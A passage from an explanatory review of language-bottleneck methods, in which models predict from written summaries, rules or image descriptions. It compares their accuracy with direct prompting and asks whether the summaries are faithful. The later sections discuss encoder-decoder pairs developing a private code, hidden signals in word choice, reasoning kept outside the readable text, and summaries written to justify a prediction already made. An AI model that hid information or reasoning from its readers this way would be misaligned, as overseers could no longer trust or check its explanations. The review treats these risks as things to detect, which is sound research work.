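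The summary did much better on correlation, where it beat the raw answers in three of the six comparisons and trailed them in the other three. When the models received only the demographic facts and a quarter or half of the other answers, the summary had the higher correlation in all twelve comparisons. If the summary had lost much of what distinguishes one person from another, its correlations should have been lower.

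Most of the raw version's lead over the summary does not seem to come from information the summary left out. When the models received only 38 demographic facts, which a summary could largely preserve, and answered directly, the raw version was already ahead by 4.3 points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Ministral 3. With all 766 answers, those leads were 4.8 and 9.8 points.

The dialogue format may explain the gap. It gives the model dozens or hundreds of examples of how to answer a survey question, including the wording and the scale, while a prose summary gives none. Adding a few sample answers to the summary prompt would test this. If that closed the gap, the summary would have kept most of the information the models could use, and the lost accuracy would have come from the way they answered.

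## Does the result hold for written rules and image descriptions?

A model can also turn labelled examples into a written rule, or an image into a written description, and predict from that text. Two studies compare rules with direct prompting of the same model. In both, direct prompting with a hundred or more examples was somewhat more accurate than predicting from a rule, but in one, rules from a trained writer did better with only five to twenty examples. Most studies of image descriptions compare a text-only classifier with a different classifier, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a description instead of the image.

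### How a rule replaces examples

Suppose a computer shop sorts messages from customers into two groups. These messages are invented:

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| My screen stays black when I switch it on. | repair |
| The fan has rattled since yesterday. | repair |
| Which graphics card fits a small case? | advice |
| Is 16 GB of memory enough for editing video? | advice |
| My old laptop died. What should I buy instead? | advice |

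Direct prompting puts all five messages and their labels before each new message, a method called in-context learning. In the bottleneck, an encoder reads the examples once and writes a rule, such as "choose repair if a device is broken, and advice otherwise". The decoder receives only the rule and the new message. Like the text about student 1585, the rule is a shared summary.

This rule gets the fifth example wrong because the customer has a broken laptop but wants to buy a new one. A decoder using the rule would make the same mistake with "My printer died, which one do you recommend?", but a model that sees the fifth example could copy its label.

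A rule can also help by explaining what a label means. In one dataset of posts about building computers, the labels were just the numbers 0 to 3. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.026 out of 1 with ten labelled posts in its prompt, and did better with a rule written from the same ten posts.

### Rules written from 5 to 100 examples

That dataset comes from *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested two small models on 90 text classification datasets. The same model predicted either from the examples or from a rule, and every prompt listed the permitted labels. The rules came from either the ordinary model or a copy trained on 3,430 other datasets with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. During training, the reward for each rule was the score an unchanged copy of the model got on 20 new examples when using that rule.

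The scores are macro F1. With only the list of labels, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.253 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.303.

| Examples | Llama: examples | Untrained rule | Trained rule | Qwen: examples | Untrained rule | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.316 | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.369 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.390 | 0.434 |
| 20 | 0.406 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.383 | 0.441 |
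| 50 | 0.424 | 0.354 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.387 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.430 | 0.336 | 0.405 | 0.482 | 0.371 | 0.424 |

Without training, the rule did worse than the examples in nine of the ten comparisons. For Llama with 100 examples, the untrained rule kept 47% of the improvement that the examples gave over the list of labels alone, and the trained rule kept 86%. For Qwen, the figures were 38% and 68%.

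Rules from the trained writer did better than prompts with the examples themselves when there were up to 20 examples, and worse from 50 on. For both models, the differences at 5 and 100 examples are statistically significant. The prompts with examples improved as more were added, while the rules stopped improving after about 20. The rules also hardly changed in length. Llama's trained rules averaged 873 tokens with 5 examples and 956 with 100, while the prompts with examples grew from 2,451 tokens to 11,531.

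The trained writer may have stopped improving partly because its training prompts were limited to 4,000 tokens, which hold about ten examples on average. But the untrained writers also stopped improving, so these small models seem to have trouble turning many examples into a better rule. This pattern fits Turgeman and Tirer's result that compression helps most when a classifier has few examples to learn from.

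Xiao and colleagues report that rules perform as well as examples while using up to 13 times fewer tokens. For Llama, this compares a rule written from 20 examples, which scored 0.433, with a prompt containing 100 examples, which scored 0.430. Someone who has 100 examples can therefore write a rule from 20 of them without lowering Llama's score. With Qwen, the same choice lowers the score by about 0.04, since its best rule scored 0.441 and its best prompt with examples scored 0.482.

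The comparison also favors the trained rules, for the same reason as in the studies of phone data and students. The model that wrote those rules was trained on 3,430 datasets, but the directly prompted model was not trained to predict from examples in its prompt. A fairer comparison uses rules written without that training, and with 100 examples these trailed direct prompting by 9 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen.

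Some of that loss depends on how the researchers asked for the rule. With 50 examples, Llama's rules scored 0.354 under one set of instructions and 0.301 under another, while Qwen did better with the second set. Two established methods of searching for a good rule, APE and GEPA, make about 2,000 and 150 model calls per dataset, respectively. At least with models of this size, their rules scored lower than those the untrained models wrote in a single attempt.

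### Cheat sheets for reasoning tasks

GPT-4.1, a stronger model, lost less accuracy when it worked from a written summary. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025), it read 100 or 150 solved problems and summarized what it needed to know for the task. It then solved new problems using this "cheat sheet" instead of the full set. The table gives averages over eight reasoning tasks.

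| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples similar to the new problem | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |

The cheat sheet was one point less accurate than the full set of examples and used a twentieth of the tokens. Compared with eight examples, the full set improved accuracy by 3.9 points and the cheat sheet by 2.9, about three-quarters as much.

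Honda and colleagues chose the eight tasks because, in a preliminary test, using many examples instead of a few had improved accuracy by more than a point. Their comparison is therefore more informative than some of the student experiments, where the record barely improved on always answering "Yes".

However, the prompt also kept two solved problems to show the answer format, so the design isn't a strict bottleneck. These examples probably account for little of the result, since even eight examples did worse than the cheat sheet. Including them also avoids a problem that may have lowered the summaries' scores in the German survey experiment, where only the raw version showed the model how to answer.

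In this comparison, a single text written in advance did at least as well as methods that retrieved examples for each new problem. The three retrieval methods had accuracies from 86.9% to 89.1%, and the second row of the table shows the best of them.

The cheat sheet worked least well on a task where the model must say whom a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if logic alone isn't enough to tell. If a sentence mentions a meeting with the director at "their office", a reader using common sense would assume the office is the director's, but the correct answer may be "ambiguous". The cheat sheet had encouraged the model to use world knowledge. When Honda and colleagues removed that advice and told the model not to rely on such knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

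The researchers could find the fault because the cheat sheet was readable, which is an advantage over a list of 150 examples. But the same instruction could go into a direct prompt, as could the sentence a teacher adds to a student's summary. They suspect models have particular difficulty writing rules that go against common sense.

The cheat sheets GPT-4.1 had written also helped a different decoder, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in most tasks. In the tasks where Gemini did worse with a cheat sheet than with a few examples, the full set of examples had not helped it either.

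GPT-4.1 may have lost less than Llama and Qwen because it writes and reads better. The tasks also differ. Solving a logic puzzle involves steps that can be written out, and the examples included written explanations of the correct answers. In text classification, the line between two labels may depend on judgments that the people who labelled the data never put into words. Zheng and colleagues found that models can pick up a pattern from examples without being able to state it, in which case a written rule can't convey it.

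### An early test with trained networks

Researchers used written rules in this way before large language models existed. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) trained a small network, the interpreter, to predict whether an image fits a description. For each new concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, a second network generated several descriptions from four example images. The program kept the description that best fitted the examples, and the interpreter used it to predict whether a fifth image showed the same concept.

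| Method | Images | Editing words |
|---|---|---|
| Examples compared directly | 64% | 62% |
| The same, with descriptions as extra training | 64% | 59% |
| Prediction through a description | 70% | 76% |

In the word-editing task, the network saw five words changed by a hidden rule and had to apply the same rule to a sixth. The network in the second row also learned from the descriptions during training but did not predict through them, and it gained nothing. This comparison makes the test stronger than many later ones, because it shows that the improvement came from predicting through the description and not just from the additional data.

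The image concepts suited the method because the dataset's creators generated each caption from the concept it described, so a short phrase could state the whole rule. Even so, the descriptions the network found rarely matched the true ones. The interpreter was right 78% of the time with the true description, 8 points more than with the descriptions the network found. The other 22 points were errors the interpreter made even with the true description. GPT-4o had the opposite problem with the simulated students, since it predicted almost perfectly from the true list but wrote poor summaries.

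### When a trained prompt becomes text

Translation into words preserved much less in an experiment that started from numbers instead of examples. A soft prompt is a short sequence of number vectors placed before a model's input, where words would normally go. Training adjusts the vectors until the model does a task well, without changing the model. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of tasks, using 450 examples for each. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate the vectors into written instructions.

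ROUGE-L measured how much of each answer's wording overlapped with the correct answer. On tasks the translator had not seen, Llama scored about 0.7 with the soft prompts and 0.22 with the translations, which kept 32% of the soft-prompt score. An earlier translation method kept only 13%.

This is a large loss with the same model, but it isn't a good estimate of how much information language can convey. Task descriptions written by people also scored only about 0.2. The translator had learned to imitate such descriptions, which state what the task is but leave out much of how to do it. Its translations did at least as well as the human description on about a quarter of the tasks.

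The measure may also exaggerate the loss. If the correct answer is "B" and the model writes "The answer is B", only one word in four matches, so the usual version of ROUGE-L gives this correct answer a score of 0.4. Training a soft prompt on 450 examples leads the model to answer in the expected form, while a written instruction may not mention that form. Xiao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by ending every prompt with the permitted labels and an instruction to write nothing else.

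The result still shows that a fluent and relevant description can leave out most of what a trained predictor has learned. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest training the translator on descriptions that break each task into smaller steps, but they haven't tested this.

### Classifying texts through named concepts

A rule describes a whole task, but a system can also write a short description of each case by answering a fixed set of questions. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built such a system for texts, based on the concept bottleneck models described earlier. A language model, rather than a person, writes the questions.

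Suppose the system predicts the star ratings of restaurant reviews and so far scores only the food and the atmosphere. Two reviews praise both, but one gives three stars because the menu is short and the other gives five. The system can't tell them apart, so it shows such cases to the language model, which proposes a new concept, menu variety. The system keeps the concept if it improves predictions on labelled reviews, and repeats the process 30 times. For a new review, the language model scores each concept as +1, 0 or −1, and a linear formula turns the scores into a prediction.

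Across 12 datasets, the system performed about as well as GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt, but not as well as a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It did well on review sentiment and less well on news and scientific texts. In fake news, for example, the concepts were harder for the language model to score.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 also scored the concepts, so comparing the bottleneck with GPT-4 is close to comparing it with direct prompting of the same model. But the bottleneck's formula was fitted to many labelled texts, while the direct prompt contained only a few. The bottleneck was less accurate than fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was trained to predict the labels directly.

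The test was also small, with only 250 texts from each dataset, because scoring every concept takes several calls to GPT-4 per text. Even if all 250 were test cases, an accuracy of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points on either side.

The method also has no way to undo a poor choice of concept made early on. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, dealt with this by repeatedly dropping one question and looking for a better one. The language model proposes replacements based on half of the training data, and the other half decides whether to accept them. In the simplest version, the probability of accepting a new question is

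α = min{ p(y₂ | y₁, new set) / p(y₂ | y₁, old set), 1 }

Here y₁ stands for the outcomes in the half that the language model used, and y₂ for those in the held-back half. If a new set of questions makes y₂ more likely, the program always accepts it. If it makes y₂ half as likely, the program accepts it half the time, which keeps the search from settling too early. The final prediction averages over the sets of questions the search has visited.

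In their test on birds, GPT-4o-mini answered four to ten yes/no questions about each photograph, such as whether the bird has a particular marking. A formula then used the answers to choose among species of the same family. This method was 68.0% accurate, compared with 66.4% for ResNet50, an ordinary image network. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely, and ResNet50 was not a strong baseline because the researchers had trained only its last layer.

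In a second test, GPT-4o answered four questions about the clinical notes of heart failure patients. Adding the answers to a hospital's existing model raised its AUC for predicting readmission from 0.60 to 0.64. The existing model used only laboratory results and similar data, so the notes gave the new version more information. Neither test had the language model predict the outcome directly from the photograph or the notes, so neither measures the accuracy gap with direct prompting.

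### Classifying images from descriptions

Most of the work on images has the same limitation. In *Reading Is Believing*, Udo and Koshinaka (2024) classified social media photographs by type of disaster and severity of damage. An existing program described each photograph, and BERT, a small language model trained on labelled examples, predicted the category from that description alone. The best classifier that used the photographs directly was ViT-Base.

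| Classifier | Disaster type | Damage severity |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, from the photograph | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| BERT, from BLIP captions | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| BERT, from BLIP-2 captions | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT, from CLIP Interrogator text | 85.1% | 79.9% |

Udo and Koshinaka conclude that a language bottleneck can be more accurate than a black-box model. Their conclusion depends on CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes prompts for image generators. It starts with an ordinary caption and adds phrases from a list of about 100,000, chosen by how well they match the image. For one photograph of a rough sea, it produced a long string of near-repetitions such as "stormy seas, stormy sea, rough seas". It also often added irrelevant phrases like "movie poster". People can read this text, but it doesn't clearly describe the picture.

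Classification from ordinary captions lost 6.1 points on disaster type and 2.2 on damage, even with the better captioning program. For example, one BLIP caption described an oil rig on a foggy day but left out the waves, so BERT labeled the photograph as showing no disaster. BLIP-2's caption mentioned a large wave, and BERT correctly labeled the photograph "hurricane".

CLIP Interrogator's lead of about one point is within the margin of error for tests of 3,213 and 5,100 photographs. The captioning programs also contain larger image networks than ViT-Base and were trained on far more images, so the result reflects differences between vision systems as well as between text and pixels. Averaging the two kinds of classifier did better than either alone, which suggests that the classifiers using text made different mistakes from those using photographs.

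*Caption Bottleneck Models* tests a stricter version. Its program deletes category names from the captions so the classifier can't read off the answer. The classifier reads several captions of each image and averages its predictions. The table compares this method with HybridCBM, which predicts from concepts but gets them from a strong image network.

| Dataset | Captions only | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|
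| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| Birds | 76.9% | 84.3% |
| Food | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Flowers | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 83.7% |

The captions did slightly better than HybridCBM on food and 15 points worse on flowers. Dishes may be easier to describe by their ingredients and appearance, while similar flowers may differ in details that a caption misses. But HybridCBM is itself a concept bottleneck with a different image network, so these differences aren't accuracy gaps in the sense used here.

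*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026) describes a related system, LangCBM. It trains an image-and-text model to describe visual concepts, and a small classifier predicts from the description. Its reported accuracy is competitive with other concept bottlenecks, but this again doesn't show how accurate the same model would be without a bottleneck.

The closest comparison for images comes from *Explanation Bottleneck Models*. In its main design, the classifier sees both the written explanation and the image, so we can learn little about the text from its accuracy. But Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a classifier that saw only the text. The table shows their results on ImageNet, where a model chooses among 1,000 categories. In every row, the classifier learned from labelled images.

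| Model that writes the text | Text only | Text and image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, untrained | 10.0% | 56.0% | 46.1 |
| BLIP, trained | 18.3% | 67.8% | 49.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 with LLaMA, untrained | 64.0% | 70.2% | 6.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 with LLaMA, trained | 71.4% | 73.0% | 1.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 with Mistral, trained | 72.1% | 74.0% | 1.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 with Vicuna, trained | 73.7% | 74.4% | 0.7 |

BLIP is a small captioning model, and its descriptions left out most of the information the classifier needed. When the researchers trained BLIP's image network to choose the category directly, its accuracy was 65.2%, 47 points higher than the text-only version's. With the larger LLaVA models, the loss nearly disappeared. Training the model that writes the descriptions also helped, reducing the gap for LLaVA 1.5 from 6.2 points to 1.5 points.

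These small gaps are the best evidence that an image description can replace the image. However, each description had to support only one decision, and training rewarded descriptions that led to the right category. Unlike in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, nothing stopped the writer from naming that category.

None of these image studies asked the model that wrote the description to choose the category directly from the image. A direct test would give a current model such as Qwen3-VL the image and a list of categories, then give the same model only its own description and the same list. It would also need results with and without category names in the description, because a model can include its answer by naming the category, but if a program removes the names, part of the accuracy loss comes from the deletion rather than from putting the image into words.

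## Does the summary show what the prediction rests on?

The summary contains all the information the decoder has about a particular student. But it doesn't show how the decoder uses that information, whether the information is true, or how the encoder derived it.

The bottleneck guarantees that facts about the student can reach the prediction only through the summary. Berthon and van der Schaar argue that it also "ensures faithful summaries" because it penalizes summaries that don't predict well, but this penalty exists only when someone trains the encoder. In their main comparison, the encoder was an ordinary prompted model, so nothing penalized a poor summary.

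The decoder also receives the question and has its own background knowledge. It may predict that any student will find 2 × 1 easier than 7 × 8, whatever the summary contains. That prediction doesn't rest on the summary, even though the summary is the decoder's only information about the student.

### Empty and swapped summaries

To find out how much the decoder relies on the text, researchers can run it again with no summary and then with another student's summary. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, define these controls for texts that describe the internal state of a language model. In the notation used here, with S′ for the swapped text and ∅ for no text, the measures are

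gain = log p(y | q, S) − log p(y | q, ∅)

penalty = log p(y | q, ∅) − log p(y | q, S′)

separation = gain + penalty

Suppose student 1585 gets 7 × 8 wrong. In this invented example, the decoder gives that outcome a probability of 0.6 with the right summary, 0.3 with no summary and 0.1 with the summary of a student who has trouble with 9s instead. With natural logarithms, the gain from the right summary over none is 0.69, the penalty for the wrong summary is 1.10 and the separation between the two summaries is 1.79. More than half of the separation comes from the penalty, so the separation would exaggerate how much the right summary helps.

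Swapping in a random student's summary tests whether the original summary contains anything specific to this student. Swapping in the summary of a similar student, who differs only in one misconception, is a harder test because it checks whether the original conveys that misconception. Lek and colleagues used the harder test, with pairs of closely related sources that have different answers.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses mismatched pairs to set the zero point of a score. The same idea works for accuracy:

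adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − swapped accuracy) / (1 − swapped accuracy)

Suppose swapped summaries scored 55% on the simulated students and 66% on Eedi. After adjustment, GPT-5's 87% on the simulated students would become 71%, and its 68% on Eedi would become 6%. These swapped scores are hypothetical, because Berthon and van der Schaar ran neither control. The control is badly needed on Eedi, where GPT-5 with a summary did no better than always answering "Yes".

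A text about a single case can also state the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. It measures how much explanations help an observer who can already see the input, separately for those that give the answer away and those that don't. It then averages the two results with equal weight. If 90 explanations give the answer away and improve accuracy by 20 points, while 10 others don't and lower it by 10, the ordinary average gain is 17 points and the adjusted gain is 5.

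A summary written to predict one score can already state the answer, unlike a shared summary written before the questions are known. In *TimeSRL*, the untrained Qwen3-4B ended one summary of phone data by calling the pattern "consistent with anxiety symptoms". It then predicted the highest possible anxiety score for a person whose actual score was 1. The reader can see what led to the mistake, but the model had made most of the judgment while writing the summary, before the prediction step.

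### Copied answers and leakage

A summary may also repeat the data instead of explaining them. GPT-5's text about student 1585 lists 31 questions from a record of 50 answers. All four additions it lists as wrong (3 + 8, 8 + 12, 6 + 15 and 15 + 8) require carrying, which it never mentions. A teacher would have to work out the misconception from the list. Qwen2.5-7B's summary consists mostly of 16 supposedly correct answers, with 9 × 8 listed twice.

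Copying answers can improve accuracy in this simulation because questions repeat. There are only 100 possible multiplications, 100 divisions, 256 additions and 256 subtractions. If the four operations are equally common, about one new question in twelve appears in a 50-answer record, and the student will get the same result again. A copied answer predicts these questions perfectly without describing what the student knows.

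To test for copying, one could delete the individual questions from each summary and run the decoder again. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean the decoder had relied more on the examples than on the description. The test matters more for the real students, whose summaries are longer and can mention nearly every answer.

Research on concept bottlenecks has studied a related problem, leakage. A model that scores a bone spur at 0.71 instead of 0.70 could use the extra digit to pass on something about the rest of the x-ray. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the outcome than the true concept does:

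I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the outcome. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept carries extra information about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both in four kinds of concept model, with one training run for each.

| Measure | CBM (the standard design) | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
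| Task leakage | 0.052 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.002 |
| Inter-concept leakage | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.000 |

ECBM has the best leakage scores, near zero, even though it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a prediction rests on the concepts.

Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that accuracy can fall when a person replaces a leaky score with the true value, because the replacement removes the hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design that rounds each concept to yes or no before the prediction.

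Words have no extra decimal places that could carry hidden information, but an encoder could still use "solid" for one group of students and "strong" for another without readers noticing. The existing measures wouldn't detect this in the student experiments. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as any accuracy above what the best predictor could reach from the true concepts. In the simulation, the true skills and misconceptions determine every answer, so that predictor is always right and no summary can exceed its accuracy. For real students, nobody has the true list of skills and misconceptions, so the best predictor's accuracy can't be calculated.

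### Better predictions without a better diagnosis

A summary can lead to accurate predictions and still be false, even if it uses words in their ordinary sense. Take a simulated student who has mastered subtraction but fails with negative results and with any number above 10. Of the 256 possible subtractions, this student gets 190 wrong. The summary "cannot subtract" therefore leads to the right prediction for 74% of subtractions, and "can subtract" for only 26%. If the encoder can't find the two misconceptions, rewarding it for accuracy favors the false summary, and a teacher who believed that summary would reteach subtraction from the beginning.

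In the student experiments, accuracy improved with training, and the summaries became more specific and better at describing the four operations. But training didn't significantly change how many real or made-up misconceptions the summaries contained, and misconceptions are the part of the diagnosis that scores for each operation can't provide.

A true statement can also make predictions worse. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) tested which traits help a model simulate people in experiments. In public goods games, where players decide how much to give to a common pot, the model's error fell when the profile included a person's tendency to withdraw after others behaved badly. The error rose when the profile described how readily the person makes commitments or rewards others, both in the data used to choose the traits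 and in a separate check. Selecting statements by their effect on accuracy could therefore remove true information that a reader would want.

To judge the summaries, Berthon and van der Schaar gave GPT-5 each summary along with the student's true skills and misconceptions. GPT-5 scored each misconception 0 if it was absent from the summary, 1 if it was implied and 2 if it was explicit. The table shows the results for student 1585, who has four misconceptions.

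| Encoder | Overall (1 to 5) | Operations described correctly | Misconception points (of 8) | Invented misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 gave its own summary full marks, although it scored that summary's account of carrying and of the number 7 as only hints. The judge didn't know which model had written each text, but a model may still give higher scores to text in its own style. The judge had the true list, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

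The scores are also inconsistent. Gemma 3 12B's summary described strong multiplication skills with "occasional errors" and got no point for multiplication. Qwen2.5-3B's summary described strong accuracy in multiplication, didn't mention errors, and got the point. GPT-4o's summary also got the point for saying that the student consistently answers multiplication questions correctly, which is false for questions with a 7. A second judge, or people checking a sample, would show how often this happens. GPT-5's possible preference for its own writing matters less for the training result, because GPT-5 was comparing different versions of Gemma's summaries.

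In another experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded the encoder for using the word "misconception". The share of summaries containing it rose from under 80% to over 95% after a few training steps. The prompt also asked the encoder to mention any misconceptions, which helps explain the high starting point.

This shows that a reward can change what a summary mentions, but not that the summary's statements are true. A summary would earn the full reward for inventing a misconception, or for reporting that the student has none. In the test group from the main training experiment, 22 of 197 students had no misconceptions. If the same mix applied here, at least 6% of the summaries used the word about a student without any. The appendix describes the reward in one place as an addition to the accuracy reward and in another as the only reward. If it was the only one, nothing in the reward would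 have discouraged false claims. Since each student's misconceptions are known in the simulator, a reward for naming the right ones would have been a better test.

### What training does to the text

The best measurements of how training affects such texts come from a method that summarizes a language model's internal state instead of a person's record. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation (a list of numbers from inside a language model) into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from that text alone. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer, much as a trained encoder does when the decoder's predictions are better.

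Lek and colleagues retrained this system on three open models and checked the texts throughout. The texts became more useful. At first, the right text made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as a closely related wrong text did, and after retraining this rose to about 3 to 11 times (separation increased from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4). But unsupported claims and writing defects, such as contradictions and repetition, also increased.

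One passage explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The resulting text gave three invented names for the person, but it was still useful because it made clear that the passage was about somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues then changed the reward. The original reward scores the reconstructor's single best guess, so a text can add helpful information without raising the score. If a text narrows four possible directions to left and right, the average of the two is still zero and the best guess doesn't improve. The new reward is higher when a text narrows the possibilities.

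| Model and reward | Questions about the source answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, original | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B, original | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B, new | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

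The new reward kept the texts about as useful and made them more truthful and readable, though most claims still lacked support. These rates probably don't apply to summaries of students, because the verbalizer receives only a list of numbers, while an encoder can read the student's answers and copy true facts from them. But the same incentive does apply, since neither reward depends on whether a statement is true.

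Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, started training from either plausible guesses about the source text or deliberately bad ones, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. According to Lek and colleagues, the different starting points led to explanations that differed in plausibility but had similar reconstruction accuracy.

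In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that the text may still describe the activation wrongly. They also note that the training objective doesn't require readable English. The texts stay fluent because the verbalizer first learns to imitate written summaries, and because a penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. *TimeSRL* and the trained student encoder use a similar penalty, which helps preserve the text's style but doesn't make the text accurate.

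### Reasoning outside the summary

The summary also doesn't show how the encoder chose what to write. In *TimeSRL*, the program deletes the encoder's reasoning before the prediction step. If the markers around that reasoning are missing, the program treats the summary as empty and gives it no reward. The prediction step can also reason, and the program discards that reasoning before extracting the score. Someone could save both pieces of reasoning separately.

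The encoder might therefore predict the score first and then write a summary to match. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) raises this objection to systems that select part of a text and predict from the selection. Such a system may actually predict, select, and then predict again, in which case the selected text is not what produced the decision. The objection is weaker when the selector has no access to the final task. A shared summary comes close to meeting that condition because its writer isn't given the questions, but *TimeSRL* doesn't, because it trains each encoder to support one particular score.

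An encoder and a decoder that learn together could also develop a private code. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Jethani and colleagues that a selector can signal the answer through which parts of the input it keeps. It could keep the first word for "yes" and the second for "no", whatever those words mean. The risk exists for *TimeSRL* because a single model writes and reads its summaries, though nothing suggests that it learned such a code. A suitable check, from *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, is to compare the reader that took part in training with an independent one. Berthon and van der Schaar reduced the risk by keeping the decoder fixed while they trained the encoder.

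Some of the encoder's computation never appears in writing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate the longest chain of computation a model can complete between two readable steps in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. For Gemma 3 27B, the upper limit is 11,662 operations, even if every token counts as readable. They suggest two ways to judge whether a text is readable. One is to test whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded, because text trained to be useful is less certain to mean what it appears to mean than text trained to resemble human writing.

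### Editing the summary

The best evidence that the decoder relies on the summary is that accuracy rose by 4.2 points when Berthon and van der Schaar added a sentence about a missing operation. If the test questions were spread evenly over the four operations and only predictions about the missing one changed, accuracy on those questions rose by about 17 points, a large effect for one sentence. However, the sentence came from the simulator's true record of the student, not from a teacher, who might be wrong. The experiment also didn't test whether a false sentence would lower accuracy by a similar amount.

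Telling the encoder about misconceptions may be more useful during training. In a separate experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar revealed two misconceptions per student during training, either to the encoder along with the student's record or directly in the summary. They then tested both systems without these hints. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.0% when the encoder had received the hints, but only from 79.4% to 79.9% when the hints had gone into the summary. The encoder probably learned to connect misconceptions with patterns of answers, and training probably encouraged this less when the misconceptions were already in the summary.

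Changing a model's output by editing the text doesn't prove that the original text was a true explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text about a planned rhyme, converted both versions back into numbers and applied the difference to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. They also edited a text to describe even numbers as penalized instead of rewarded, and the model's outputs changed too. Šekrst and Geld accept that the second result shows a causal connection, but note that the model may be responding to the content of the edit, as it would to a prompt with the same statement.

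None of these experiments shows that people can use the summaries. Berthon and van der Schaar had no human readers, Lek and colleagues used a language model as judge, and *TimeSRL* proposes that clinicians could correct its summaries but did not try it. Researchers could test this directly by giving teachers a summary and asking them to predict the decoder's answers to new questions, while a second group does the same with another student's summary. The teachers could then correct any errors they find, and the researchers could measure whether the decoder's predictions improve.
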